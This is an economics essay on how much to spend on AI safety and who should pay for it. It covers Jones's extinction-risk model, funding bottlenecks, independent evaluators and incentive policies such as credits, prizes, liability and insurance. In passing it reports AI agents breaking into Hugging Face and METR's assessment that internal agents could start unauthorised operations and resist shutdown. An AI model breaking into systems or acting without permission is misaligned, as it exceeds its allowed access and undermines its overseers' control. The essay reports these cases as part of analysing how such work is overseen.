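In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to calculate how much a society should spend to avoid extinction from AI. He starts with the value of about $10m that American agencies place on saving a life when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual GDP per head. Spread over 10 to 20 years, this comes to 5–10% of income a year, if the spending removes the whole risk.

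Spending probably would not remove all of it, so Jones built a model in which each extra dollar achieves less than the last. Let x be spending and δ(x) the risk that remains:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α measures how well the spending works. Society should spend until another dollar today is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones's main case makes these assumptions:

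- **Risk:** a 1% chance of extinction, which arrives once, after ten years.
- **Removable share:** half of the risk.
- **Effectiveness:** spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- **Value of a life:** $10m, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption.
- **Future generations:** no value at all.

With these numbers, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. If he also counts one future generation, equal in size to the present population, it is 29.5%. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it.

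Jones cautiously concludes from this that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. For the United States, that is more than $310bn a year, according to an article from Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026). The donors on Manifund's list together expect to give about 0.6% of that amount in 2026.

However, the percentages in Jones's March 2025 paper seem too high for his own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the remaining life of an average person ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption in today's terms, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP, a quarter of the cost.

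The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of income, but treats the income of a whole ten-year period as if it were one year's. When both are in the same units, 15.8% is the right answer for a 10% risk of extinction, and a 1% risk justifies no spending. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP. A risk that high is not an extreme assumption, since the median AI researcher in a survey Jones cites put it at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the model counted one future generation, a 1% risk would justify spending between 2% and 3% of GDP.

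The answer depends even more on effectiveness, for which Jones had no data. A simpler calculation avoids having to assume a value for it. If Americans' remaining lives are worth $7.5m each in ten years' time, which is Jones's figure, a 1% risk to 340 million people is an expected loss of about $25tn. Leaving out interest, spending can then be judged by how much of the risk it would have to remove to be worthwhile:

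| Annual spending for ten years | Total cost | Share of a 1% risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| **$1.85bn** (donors' expected total for 2026) | $18.5bn | About 1 part in 1,400 |
| **$310bn** (1% of American GDP) | $3.1tn | About 1 part in 8 |

Donors' present spending is easy to justify on this basis, even for someone who thinks the research will probably fail. The case for $310bn a year is much less certain. Safety research might remove an eighth of the risk, but nobody has shown that it would, or that so much money could be spent well. The field could still grow many times over before its spending reached that amount.

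Jones's figures also cover every kind of effort to reduce the risk, not only research. He draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by working less and going out less. The equivalent for AI might be slower development, which could cost a great deal without funding any research.

His model also treats society as one person who makes a single decision. But an individual who spent $100,000 on safety research while others spent nothing would hardly change their own risk of dying. The calculation estimates what people would be willing to pay if everyone else paid too, and that agreement is hard to reach when the benefits are diffuse.

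### Are people and ideas the real limit?

Some funders say they have had trouble finding good ways to spend the money they already have. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organisation had too few staff to make grants and had trouble hiring more. He added that when his team looked for what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

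The shortage of grantmakers has probably become more serious as the money has grown. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this job. If they direct $1.85bn this year, each will handle $30m to $60m. Some grant decisions are already late. Schmidt Sciences had planned to decide two calls for proposals by the summer but had not announced the winners by 1 November, according to Manifund.

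A shortage of researchers would be harder to fix, because training a researcher takes years and new ideas can't be produced on a schedule. In Acemoglu's model of the direction of research, the number of scientists is fixed. If the same were true of safety researchers, more money would raise their pay without producing more research. FAR.AI, for example, might fill its new positions with people from other nonprofits.

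Some evidence suggests that there are more projects worth funding than money to fund them. In the first round of grantmaking.ai, a small-grants programme housed by Manifund, 581 projects applied for a share of $1m. Reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 received money, averaging about $30,000 each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a larger funder, recommended $63m of grants in its main 2026 round, after forecasting between $14m and $28m. The additional projects were not necessarily good, since reviewers may have lowered their standards when there was more money to give.

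The shortage of researchers is partly due to a lack of money. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, but cannot match the shares that developers give their staff. A larger budget could draw some of those researchers out of the companies or persuade people in other fields to retrain. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full time. Money can also now buy some research without hiring anybody. Resolution, for example, plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help work out proofs.

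A sudden tenfold increase in funding over the next year or two would probably waste a lot of money. But over a decade, the number of researchers and grantmakers will depend on how much funding people expect when they choose a career. They have less reason to risk a career in a field that relies on two or three donors, or on the price of AI shares.

### Free riding between countries

Countries have the same problem as foundations. Faias and colleagues note that economists have used the 1986 model to study military alliances and global pollution. Suppose a $1bn safety programme would prevent an expected 5,000 deaths, spread evenly across the world's population. At $10m a life, the programme is worth $50bn. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its share of the benefit is $2bn, and it would gain even if it paid the full cost. Britain has less than 1%, so its share is about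 $400m. A British government that counted only British lives would not fund the programme alone, and might hope that the United States would.

In practice Britain has taken the lead in organising the Alignment Project, so governments evidently have other motives, such as attracting researchers or gaining influence over international rules. Bringing in Canada and private partners also spreads the cost, but each partner that joins gives the others a reason to contribute less, unless its contribution is conditional on theirs.

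## Who pays for independent evaluation, and does the payer affect the result?

The same donors and governments that fund other safety research also fund independent evaluation. Researchers can study alignment using public models, but an evaluator who wants to test a model before its release, or to learn how a company uses it internally, needs the developer's permission, which these funders cannot give. The developer also has a great deal to gain or lose from the result.

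### Who gains from a test result

A published test result is a public good, like a public benchmark, so everyone who relies on it would rather someone else paid for it. The developer is the most likely to pay, because one good result can win sales from thousands of buyers. A bad result mainly benefits the public, who can then avoid the harm, and it usually costs the developer money.

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would do $300m of harm to the public. A test costs $2m and always finds any such fault. A published pass brings the developer $10m in extra profit. A published failure costs the developer $40m, because it has to delay the launch and repair the model, which prevents the harm. The table compares three tests that the developer could buy.

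| Test | Developer's expected gain, after paying for the test | Public's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest, and always published** | −$2m | $60m |
| **Honest, but published only if the model passes** | $6m | $0 |
| **A pass for every model** | $8m | $0 |

The developer gains most from an evaluator that passes everything, and would prefer no test to an honest one whose results it cannot withhold. An evaluator that wants repeat business from the developer therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

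If buyers expect every sound model to have a published pass, they may eventually become suspicious of a model without one, and a pass that every model gets may stop impressing them. The developer may also want accurate results so that it can fix embarrassing faults before customers find them, but a private test is enough for that and leaves the public no better informed.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

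Companies in many industries choose and pay the firms that check them. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

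The plants hired and paid their auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, but it thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

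The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them kept the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), so the fee no longer came from the plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
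- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some plants in the ordinary system, which let the researchers compare what auditors reported under each system with what was coming out of the plants.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
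|---|---|---|
| **Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit** | 29% | About 5% |
| **Auditors' readings for smoke particles that were just below the limit** | 73% | 39% |
| **Back-check readings for smoke particles that were just below the limit** | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for smoke particles, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the large number of readings just below the limit suggests that some auditors were still inventing readings.

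Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. The difference therefore came from the terms of the work, not from better firms joining the scheme.

### Did the plants become cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at those with ordinary audits. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for some of the overall difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest readings, the estimated overall difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

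The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them all together. Higher fees alone are an unlikely explanation, since the average fee rose by about 21,000 rupees but doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began, so the new pay probably helped, though something else could have changed at the same time.

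### What carries over to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that evaluators can give different results when the company they are checking no longer hires and pays them. A study of credit ratings that Duflo and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the agency that charged the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

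Back-checks could also work for AI, with a second team repeating a random sample of an evaluator's tests. In one respect this would be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep a model unchanged between tests, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

Other parts of the reform are harder to copy:

- **Compulsion.** Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit by law, and even so, only 64 to 74% of them did so each year. In the United States, AI testing is largely voluntary.
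- **A clear limit.** Auditors and colleges measured the same chemicals by the same methods and compared them with a legal limit. AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure. Repeating a test would expose invented results, but not a test that misses the danger.
- **Numbers.** More than 30 audit firms took part each year, so the researchers could assign them at random. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and there are only a handful of leading developers for them to test.
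- **Penalties.** Plants cleaned up because an honest report could lead to a penalty. A report on an AI model may embarrass its developer and have no other consequence.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI evaluations may also mislead in a different way. In Gujarat, auditors made up numbers, but an honest AI evaluator can still mislead the public if a developer decides what the evaluator may see and publish.

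### What governments spend

UK AISI, the better funded of the two government evaluators, tests leading AI systems before their release and works with the companies on safety. On 24 October 2026 the British government promised it another £120m, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about $161m at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

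The American equivalent receives $10m a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. This implies a British budget of about $80m a year. If the additional money covers three years, it will increase that budget by about two thirds.

The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its $10m is about 3 cents for each American. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this amount "insufficient". He proposed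 an amendment to raise it to $100m a year but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

Few members of the public will campaign over 3 cents, but OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reports. A developer may gain from a credible public tester, because a pass from a government body could reassure customers more than the developer's own tests do. It could also prefer a single national tester to several demanding ones. OpenAI's support is evidence that developers value some evaluation, but not that they would welcome unfavourable results.

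Public funding protects an evaluator from pressure by the developer, but not by the government. The American centre hired a director in April 2026 and lost them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent leader since, and it has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Neither has been shown to have happened, but the public has little to rely on if the centre does not publish, whoever funds it.

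### What donors pay for

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, has the strictest funding rules of the evaluators described here. It accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. Foundations and individuals provide most of its income. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports it, and the European Union's AI Office pays it a small amount for technical advice.

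METR's *Why donate?* argues that having many independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Having many donors also makes METR less likely to close if it loses one. But METR still has to raise the money. In its *November 2025 progress report*, it asked for about $5m for each main area of work in 2026. Two of these areas would cost about as much as the entire American centre.

Much of the funding for independent evaluation pays for staff. METR founder Elizabeth Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that checking a developer's safety claims requires people who understand the latest research, and that METR has to compete with the developers to hire them. When developers raise salaries, evaluating their claims costs more too.

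Redwood Research relies more heavily on one donor. Its $36m grant from Coefficient Giving is more than three years of the American centre's budget. Stan reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Coefficient Giving had made the grant eight months earlier, so Redwood already had staff when OpenAI needed outside investigators.

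This is a good argument for funding evaluators in advance, since nobody can train a team in the week after an accident. A donor's grant to Redwood is similar to the central pool in Gujarat, but OpenAI, the company under investigation, still chose its investigator. Random assignment in Gujarat was meant to prevent that.

Donors can also influence results. Many donors to AI evaluation worry about catastrophic risks, so an evaluator might expect an alarming result to attract more grants than a reassuring one. Having several donors reduces this danger only if they do not all share the same concerns.

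### Influence without payment

Despite its rules, METR still depends on developers in some respects. Companies give it substantial free access to their models. This access would cost money to replace, and a company could withdraw it after an unwelcome report. METR also needs confidential information. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames.

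METR gives the clearest account of how access can affect an evaluation. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared private information on how they use and monitor AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without permission and avoid being shut down.

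METR had more freedom than in some earlier work, when companies had the right to review and approve its reports. This time they could approve only the release of their own private information, and METR told them about the final report a week before publication. But the companies still had considerable influence:

- Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the release of its information.
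- Companies could remove private details. METR told readers about a removal only when it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR avoided drawing attention to comparisons between the companies.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced the project's design and some of its decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. It found that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, though not ones that would be very hard to stop. An evaluator that depends on developers for access can evidently still publish a worrying result about the industry as a whole. It is less clear that it could publish one about a single company, which could have quietly withdrawn from the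 project.

A reader of the report commented that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation. This may change after an accident, when a developer wants an outsider to vouch for it. Ordinarily, though, another $5m would not improve METR's bargaining position much, because donations don't give it a right to see a company's records.

### When developers put money into a pool

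Developers can support evaluation without hiring their own evaluators by paying into a shared fund. The main attempt is the industry's AI Safety Fund of more than $10m. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn. One round gave more than $5m to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Several of the projects developed tests, including tests of whether AI agents could carry out tasks that might cause large-scale harm.

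A pool weakens the link between one company's money and one evaluator's result. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over. It now controls the remaining money, so an evaluator that hopes for another grant has a reason not to offend the Forum's members. Unlike the pool in Gujarat, the fund pays for research projects and does not assign evaluators to companies.

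Some company money goes through the British government. OpenAI has pledged £5.6m to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's total funding, and Microsoft has also promised support, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This money pays for alignment research, not for tests of either company's models. But the institute that runs the project also tests leading models, and it now has another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose work it may need to criticise.

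### Four possible payers

The table compares the main ways to pay for evaluation. Its entries for insurers are based on their incentives, not on a record of testing AI models.

| Payer | Independence from the developer | Access to models and records | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer** | Weak if it chooses the evaluator and controls publication | Good, but on its own terms | Lasts while the results are useful to it |
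| **Donors** | Strong on money, weaker if access is voluntary | Needs the developer's consent | Depends on a few donors, some with fortunes tied to AI |
| **The state** | Strong on money, but officials may interfere | A law can require it | Depends on budgets and elections |
| **Insurers** | Mixed, because they also want the developer's business | They can refuse cover without it | Lasts while developers buy insurance |

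Of the four payers, only the state can compel every developer to cooperate, so state funding is the closest match to the system in Gujarat. A law could also separate access from funding by requiring developers to admit donor-funded evaluators. That would help METR more than a larger grant would, but it would not protect a government evaluator from political pressure.

Unlike the other payers, an insurer that must pay for an accident loses money if it accepts a false pass, so it should want accurate tests. But it will care only about the losses it covers. If a policy pays at most $500m, an accident that does $100bn of harm costs the insurer no more than one that does $500m. The insurer would also have little reason to publish what it learns, since rivals could use the results to set their own prices. And a developer that can choose between insurers, or go without insurance, may pick whichever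 option involves the least scrutiny. Even if the law required insurance, the developer could still choose the least demanding insurer.

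## What could move money towards work with diffuse benefits?

Governments and donors can make neglected research worthwhile for a company by paying part of its cost, by rewarding the result, or by making the company pay for harm it fails to prevent. They can also fund the work themselves. In the invented example, a safety method costs $80m and is worth $20m to the developer that makes it, $40m to its four rivals and $2bn to the public. The table shows how much help the developers would need to break even.

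| | One developer acting alone | Five developers pooling their gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortfall** | $60m | $20m |
| **Tax credit, as a share of the cost** | 75% | 25% |
| **Prize** | $60m | $20m |
| **Liability, as a share of the public's $2bn** | 3% | 1% |

With a 50% credit, the five developers would gain $20m between them if they cooperated, but a developer acting alone would still lose $20m. Cooperating cuts the outside help they need by two thirds.

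Credits and prizes differ in who bears the risk of failure. If the research has only a 50% chance of success, a lone developer needs either an 87.5% credit or a $140m prize. Both cost the government $70m on average. With the prize, the government pays nothing if the research fails, but the developer has to raise the whole $80m upfront, which a small company may be unable to do.

### A tax credit like the one for orphan drugs

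Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* that tax policy could become a powerful tool for making AI safer. A clear advantage of a tax credit modelled on the Orphan Drug Act is that companies would choose the projects, so officials would not need to predict which methods will work.

The main drawback of a credit is that the government pays for work that would happen anyway. Suppose a developer already spends $400m a year making its models more reliable, because customers pay for reliability. If a 50% credit covers all safety research, the government pays $200m before any new work begins. The $80m method still loses money for a developer acting alone, so the $200m buys no new research.

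The government could limit the credit to spending above an earlier year's level. But AI companies are growing fast, and many would have increased their spending even without a credit. They could also relabel product work as safety research to make the increase look larger.

Relabelling would probably be easier than it was for drug companies, which had to find a group of fewer than 200,000 patients, because safety research has no such threshold. The government could list neglected subjects instead, but the list would go out of date. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling misaligned models, yet OpenAI now has a commercial reason to monitor its coding agents. Officials could also use the method of Ren and colleagues to exclude work measured by benchmarks whose scores closely follow models' general ability. That would exclude a lot of product research, but also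 some useful work on making models truthful.

The Act's other reward, seven years of market exclusivity, would do harm here. If each of the five developers' models causes a fifth of the damage, a method that only one developer may use is worth $400m to the public instead of $2bn. Giving the credit only to companies that publish their results would make more sense.

A credit pays for researchers and computing power, but not for sales lost if the research delays a product. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, suggests that developers may see research on security and responsible AI as an obstacle to getting products to market. An ordinary credit is also worth nothing to a nonprofit that pays no tax.

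### What happened when vaccines became more profitable

A prize or a promise to buy makes the result more valuable instead of making the research cheaper. Some of the best evidence on how companies respond comes from Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004). Finkelstein studied three American policies that were meant to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines, but that also raised the profit a company could expect from a new one:

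- In 1986, the government announced a public fund that would protect the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. The fund took effect in 1988, and a tax on the vaccines paid for it.
- In 1991, health officials recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine.
- In 1993, Medicare began to cover the full cost of flu vaccination.

Finkelstein compared vaccine trials for the affected diseases with trials for 26 other diseases from 1983 to 1999. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year, which Finkelstein describes as a 2.5-fold increase. Trial numbers for the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so the policies probably caused the change. More new vaccines also reached the market after about seven years.

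Companies spent only about 6 cents more a year on research for each extra $1 of expected annual revenue. At that rate, an extra $80m of research a year would require about $1.3bn of extra annual revenue. Requiring businesses to buy safety tools would therefore be an expensive way to pay for research, unless the tools were worth buying anyway.

Finkelstein found no clear effect on earlier stages of research, such as animal tests and patents, though the data on these were less reliable. Clinical trials rose within about a year, and at first nearly all the increase came from companies that already sold a vaccine. These companies seem to have already developed products that had not been worth testing until then. A larger market for AI safety might likewise bring known methods into use without producing many new ideas.

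Some of the new research was also wasteful. The existing hepatitis B vaccine worked very well, so another one would mostly have taken sales from it. This waste came to about $20m a year, compared with the $7bn a year that the extra vaccinations were worth. The flu vaccine had more room for improvement. Finkelstein credits the Medicare policy with a more effective nasal vaccine worth at least $4.3bn a year, more than the policy's direct effect on vaccination was worth. That figure assumes that regulators would approve the nasal vaccine for elderly people, which they had not done at the time.

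### Promising to buy something that does not exist yet

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to top up the price of a future product if it meets a technical standard. In return, the seller agrees to charge users close to the cost of production. This avoids the problem Arrow saw in rewarding discoverers through high prices, because donors provide the reward.

The main trial of the idea began in 2007, when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Poorer countries needed 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to supply 30 million, or 15%, could earn 15% of the fund.

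Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that more than 150 million children received the vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They helped design the scheme, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which donors bought for the same countries without an advance commitment. Coverage in these countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immune to pneumococcus.

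Other factors may explain part of that difference. *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, commissioned by Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, mentions other programmes to speed up vaccination and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization. It concludes that the commitment was not solely responsible.

The evidence that it led to new research is much weaker. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières points out in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that other manufacturers were already developing theirs. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money. In its final evaluation, Gavi also found no evidence that the commitment sped up the development of new vaccines, although supply and uptake grew.

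MSF also argues that the donors paid too much. Kremer and colleagues reply that paying too little would have been a worse mistake, because children would have gone without the vaccine if the companies had refused the price. In one of their calculations, $3.50 is a better price than $2 if the lower price carries even a 4% risk of refusal. But both companies continued to supply the vaccine when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one of them would probably have accepted less from the start.

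A commitment to buy a nearly finished product mainly encourages companies to build factories. Kremer and colleagues think that commitments for products further from completion could bring larger benefits, but that nearer ones attract more political support. Companies with a product almost ready have the most reason to lobby, and politicians want a success while they are still in office. Companies also lobby for a technical standard that fits their product and excludes their rivals'. A commitment for AI safety would face the same pressure from developers whose existing tools met some possible standards but not others.

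In the $80m example, a donor could promise the developer $15m for each of the four rivals that adopted its method, provided they could use it for free. That would close the $60m gap, and adoption would be some evidence that the method works outside the company that invented it. The donor would have to check that the rivals were using the method and had not just signed up as a favour.

### Which safety results can a buyer describe in advance?

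Pull funding needs a rule for who gets paid, written before the research begins. The vaccine donors could specify which strains a vaccine had to cover. Some safety results are almost as easy to describe:

- **A secured system.** A hired team with a fixed budget tries for six months to steal a model, and fails.
- **A detector.** An independent team hides faults in a set of test models, and a new tool finds at least 90% of them.
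- **A benchmark score.** A model reaches a set score on questions that its developer has never seen.

Developers may still work to pass the test and neglect the danger it is meant to measure. Secret questions and new test models each year would make this harder, but somebody would have to pay for them.

Assurance about an unprecedented risk is much harder to buy this way. Suppose a method cuts the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade from 5% to 1%. If a donor offers a prize for ten years without a catastrophe, the method's inventor has a 99% chance of collecting it, but the inventor of a useless method still has a 95% chance. Since the good method raises the chance of winning by only 4 percentage points, the prize would have to be $1.5bn for its inventor to expect $60m more than the inventor of the useless one.

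The donor could pay for good performance in tests instead. But a model might behave well in every test and still behave badly in a situation that no tester imagined. To account for such situations, the donor would have to rely on experts to judge how convincing the research was. The prize would then be much like a grant, except that the money would arrive later and the researcher would bear the risk.

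### Making companies pay for harm

Liability requires less foresight, because the payment depends on the harm that occurs. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024, revised January 2025) compares liability with a ban on using a harmful technology, a ban on research into it, and a tax on its use. In the model, scientists choose between two technologies, either of which may harm outsiders, and people usually discover the harm only by using them.

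A simplified example with one technology shows why bans do badly. The current version is worth $10 to each user but does $15 of harm to outsiders. Research has a 50% chance of producing a version that is worth $20 and does the same harm.

| Policy | What happens | Average gain to society per user |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on research** | People keep using the present version | −$5 |
| **Ban on use** | Nobody uses the technology, so nobody improves it | $0 |
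| **$15 tax, or full liability** | Nobody uses the present version, but scientists try to improve it | $2.50 |

Liability does better than a tax when the harm is uncertain. Gans assumes that officials can tax only known harm. Suppose the improved technology, worth $20 to each user with $15 of known harm, now competes with a new one worth $10 that has a 40% chance of doing $15 of harm. With a tax on known harm, users gain $5 from the improved technology and $10 from the new one, so they choose the new one. If they must pay for whatever harm occurs, they gain only $4 on average from the new one, so they choose the improved one, which is also better for society.

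Liability works only if users can pay for the harm they cause. If they can't be made to pay more than the $10 that the second technology is worth to them, their expected payment falls from $6 to $4. The second technology then seems to be worth $6 after that payment, and users choose it after all. Gans proves that in the model even this limited liability does at least as well as a tax, which does at least as well as a ban on use.

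The ranking can change when the harm is very large. If the technology did $25 of harm, even the improved version would not be worth using, which strengthens the case for a ban. The model also assumes that society can learn from harm and adjust, which it could not do after an irreversible catastrophe. Gans notes that the case for caution, and for doing research first, is stronger if that research can reveal harm before anyone uses a technology.

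Research in this model makes a technology more useful but never less harmful. In some cases, the best response to a known harm is to put more scientists to work on the same technology until its benefits outweigh the damage. The ranking is therefore evidence about how to influence the choice between technologies, and only indirect evidence that liability would move money towards safety research.

Liability for 3% of the $2bn, or $60m, closes the developer's gap on the $80m method. But courts normally hold a company responsible only for its own products. If the developer's models cause a fifth of the harm, it would have to bear 15% of that fifth to reach $60m. Bearing 15% is still far from full compensation, so the method could be worth developing even in a legal system where most victims recover nothing.

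Liability can also discourage useful products. One of the three policies that Finkelstein studied made vaccines more attractive to develop by protecting their makers from lawsuits. Vaccines benefit many people who never pay for them, so a maker liable for every injury could bear a larger share of the harm than it received of the benefit. In Choi and colleagues' model, liability can likewise discourage useful AI products when developers must bear all the harm.

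### When victims cannot collect

Trout points out that courts always struggle with harms that are diffuse or have no clear chain of causes. If local newspapers close because of changes in advertising, business models and social media algorithms, it isn't clear whom anyone could sue, or for what. Liability therefore helps least with the part of public-interest alignment that protects many people from small harms.

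A concentrated disaster is easier to trace, but may cost more than the company has. Suppose the method's $2bn benefit comes from cutting the chance of a $5tn catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. A developer worth $100bn can lose at most that much, even if the law makes it liable for everything. The reduction is therefore worth at most $40m to the developer, less than the $60m it needs.

The leading developers can probably pay for smaller disasters. In 2025 Trout considered a bill of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily have paid it, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised about $81bn from its share sale, so a $20bn bill is now much less likely to bankrupt it.

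### Could compulsory insurance fund shared research?

Trout concluded that the bigger problem was the race between developers, together with the spillovers that discourage each from paying for safety research. The December 2025 proposal would make the few leading developers insure against specific catastrophes, such as an attack with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need at least about $2bn of cover from an insurer with a high financial-strength rating.

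Ordinary insurers would probably not offer this much. Trout expects a few might provide several hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of 6 to 10% of that amount, but expects cover well above $500m to be hard to find. The developers would then have a strong reason to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurers to form a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

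A mutual could fund safety research for several reasons:

- Every leading developer would have to join, so none could leave the cost to the others.
- The mutual would save money whenever a safety method reduced accidents at any of its members. An insurer with competitors can lose customers to them after paying to make those customers safer.
- Members could lend it engineers, as nuclear power companies do with their own industry bodies.

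Nuclear power provides the closest precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool rather than a mutual, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and charges more for riskier ones. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals, and there is some evidence that insurers with a monopoly do more to prevent losses. But the evidence is mostly case studies, and industries already willing to cooperate may have been more likely to form a mutual.

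In the $80m example, the five developers are $20m short even when they pool their gains. A mutual would close that gap if the method saved it at least $20m in claims. The saving depends on the kind of accident the method prevents. The table assumes the mutual pays the first $2bn of any loss.

| Source of the method's $2bn benefit | Expected saving in claims |
|---|---|
| **A 10-point cut in the chance of a $20bn accident** | $200m |
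| **A 0.04-point cut in the chance of a $5tn catastrophe** | $0.8m |

The mutual would pay for the method in the first case but not in the second, although the public benefits equally in both. Trout argues that work on insurable disasters should also reduce the risk of larger ones if the two have similar causes. For losses that no private insurer can cover, Trout has suggested that the government charge premiums itself and spend some of the money on safety.

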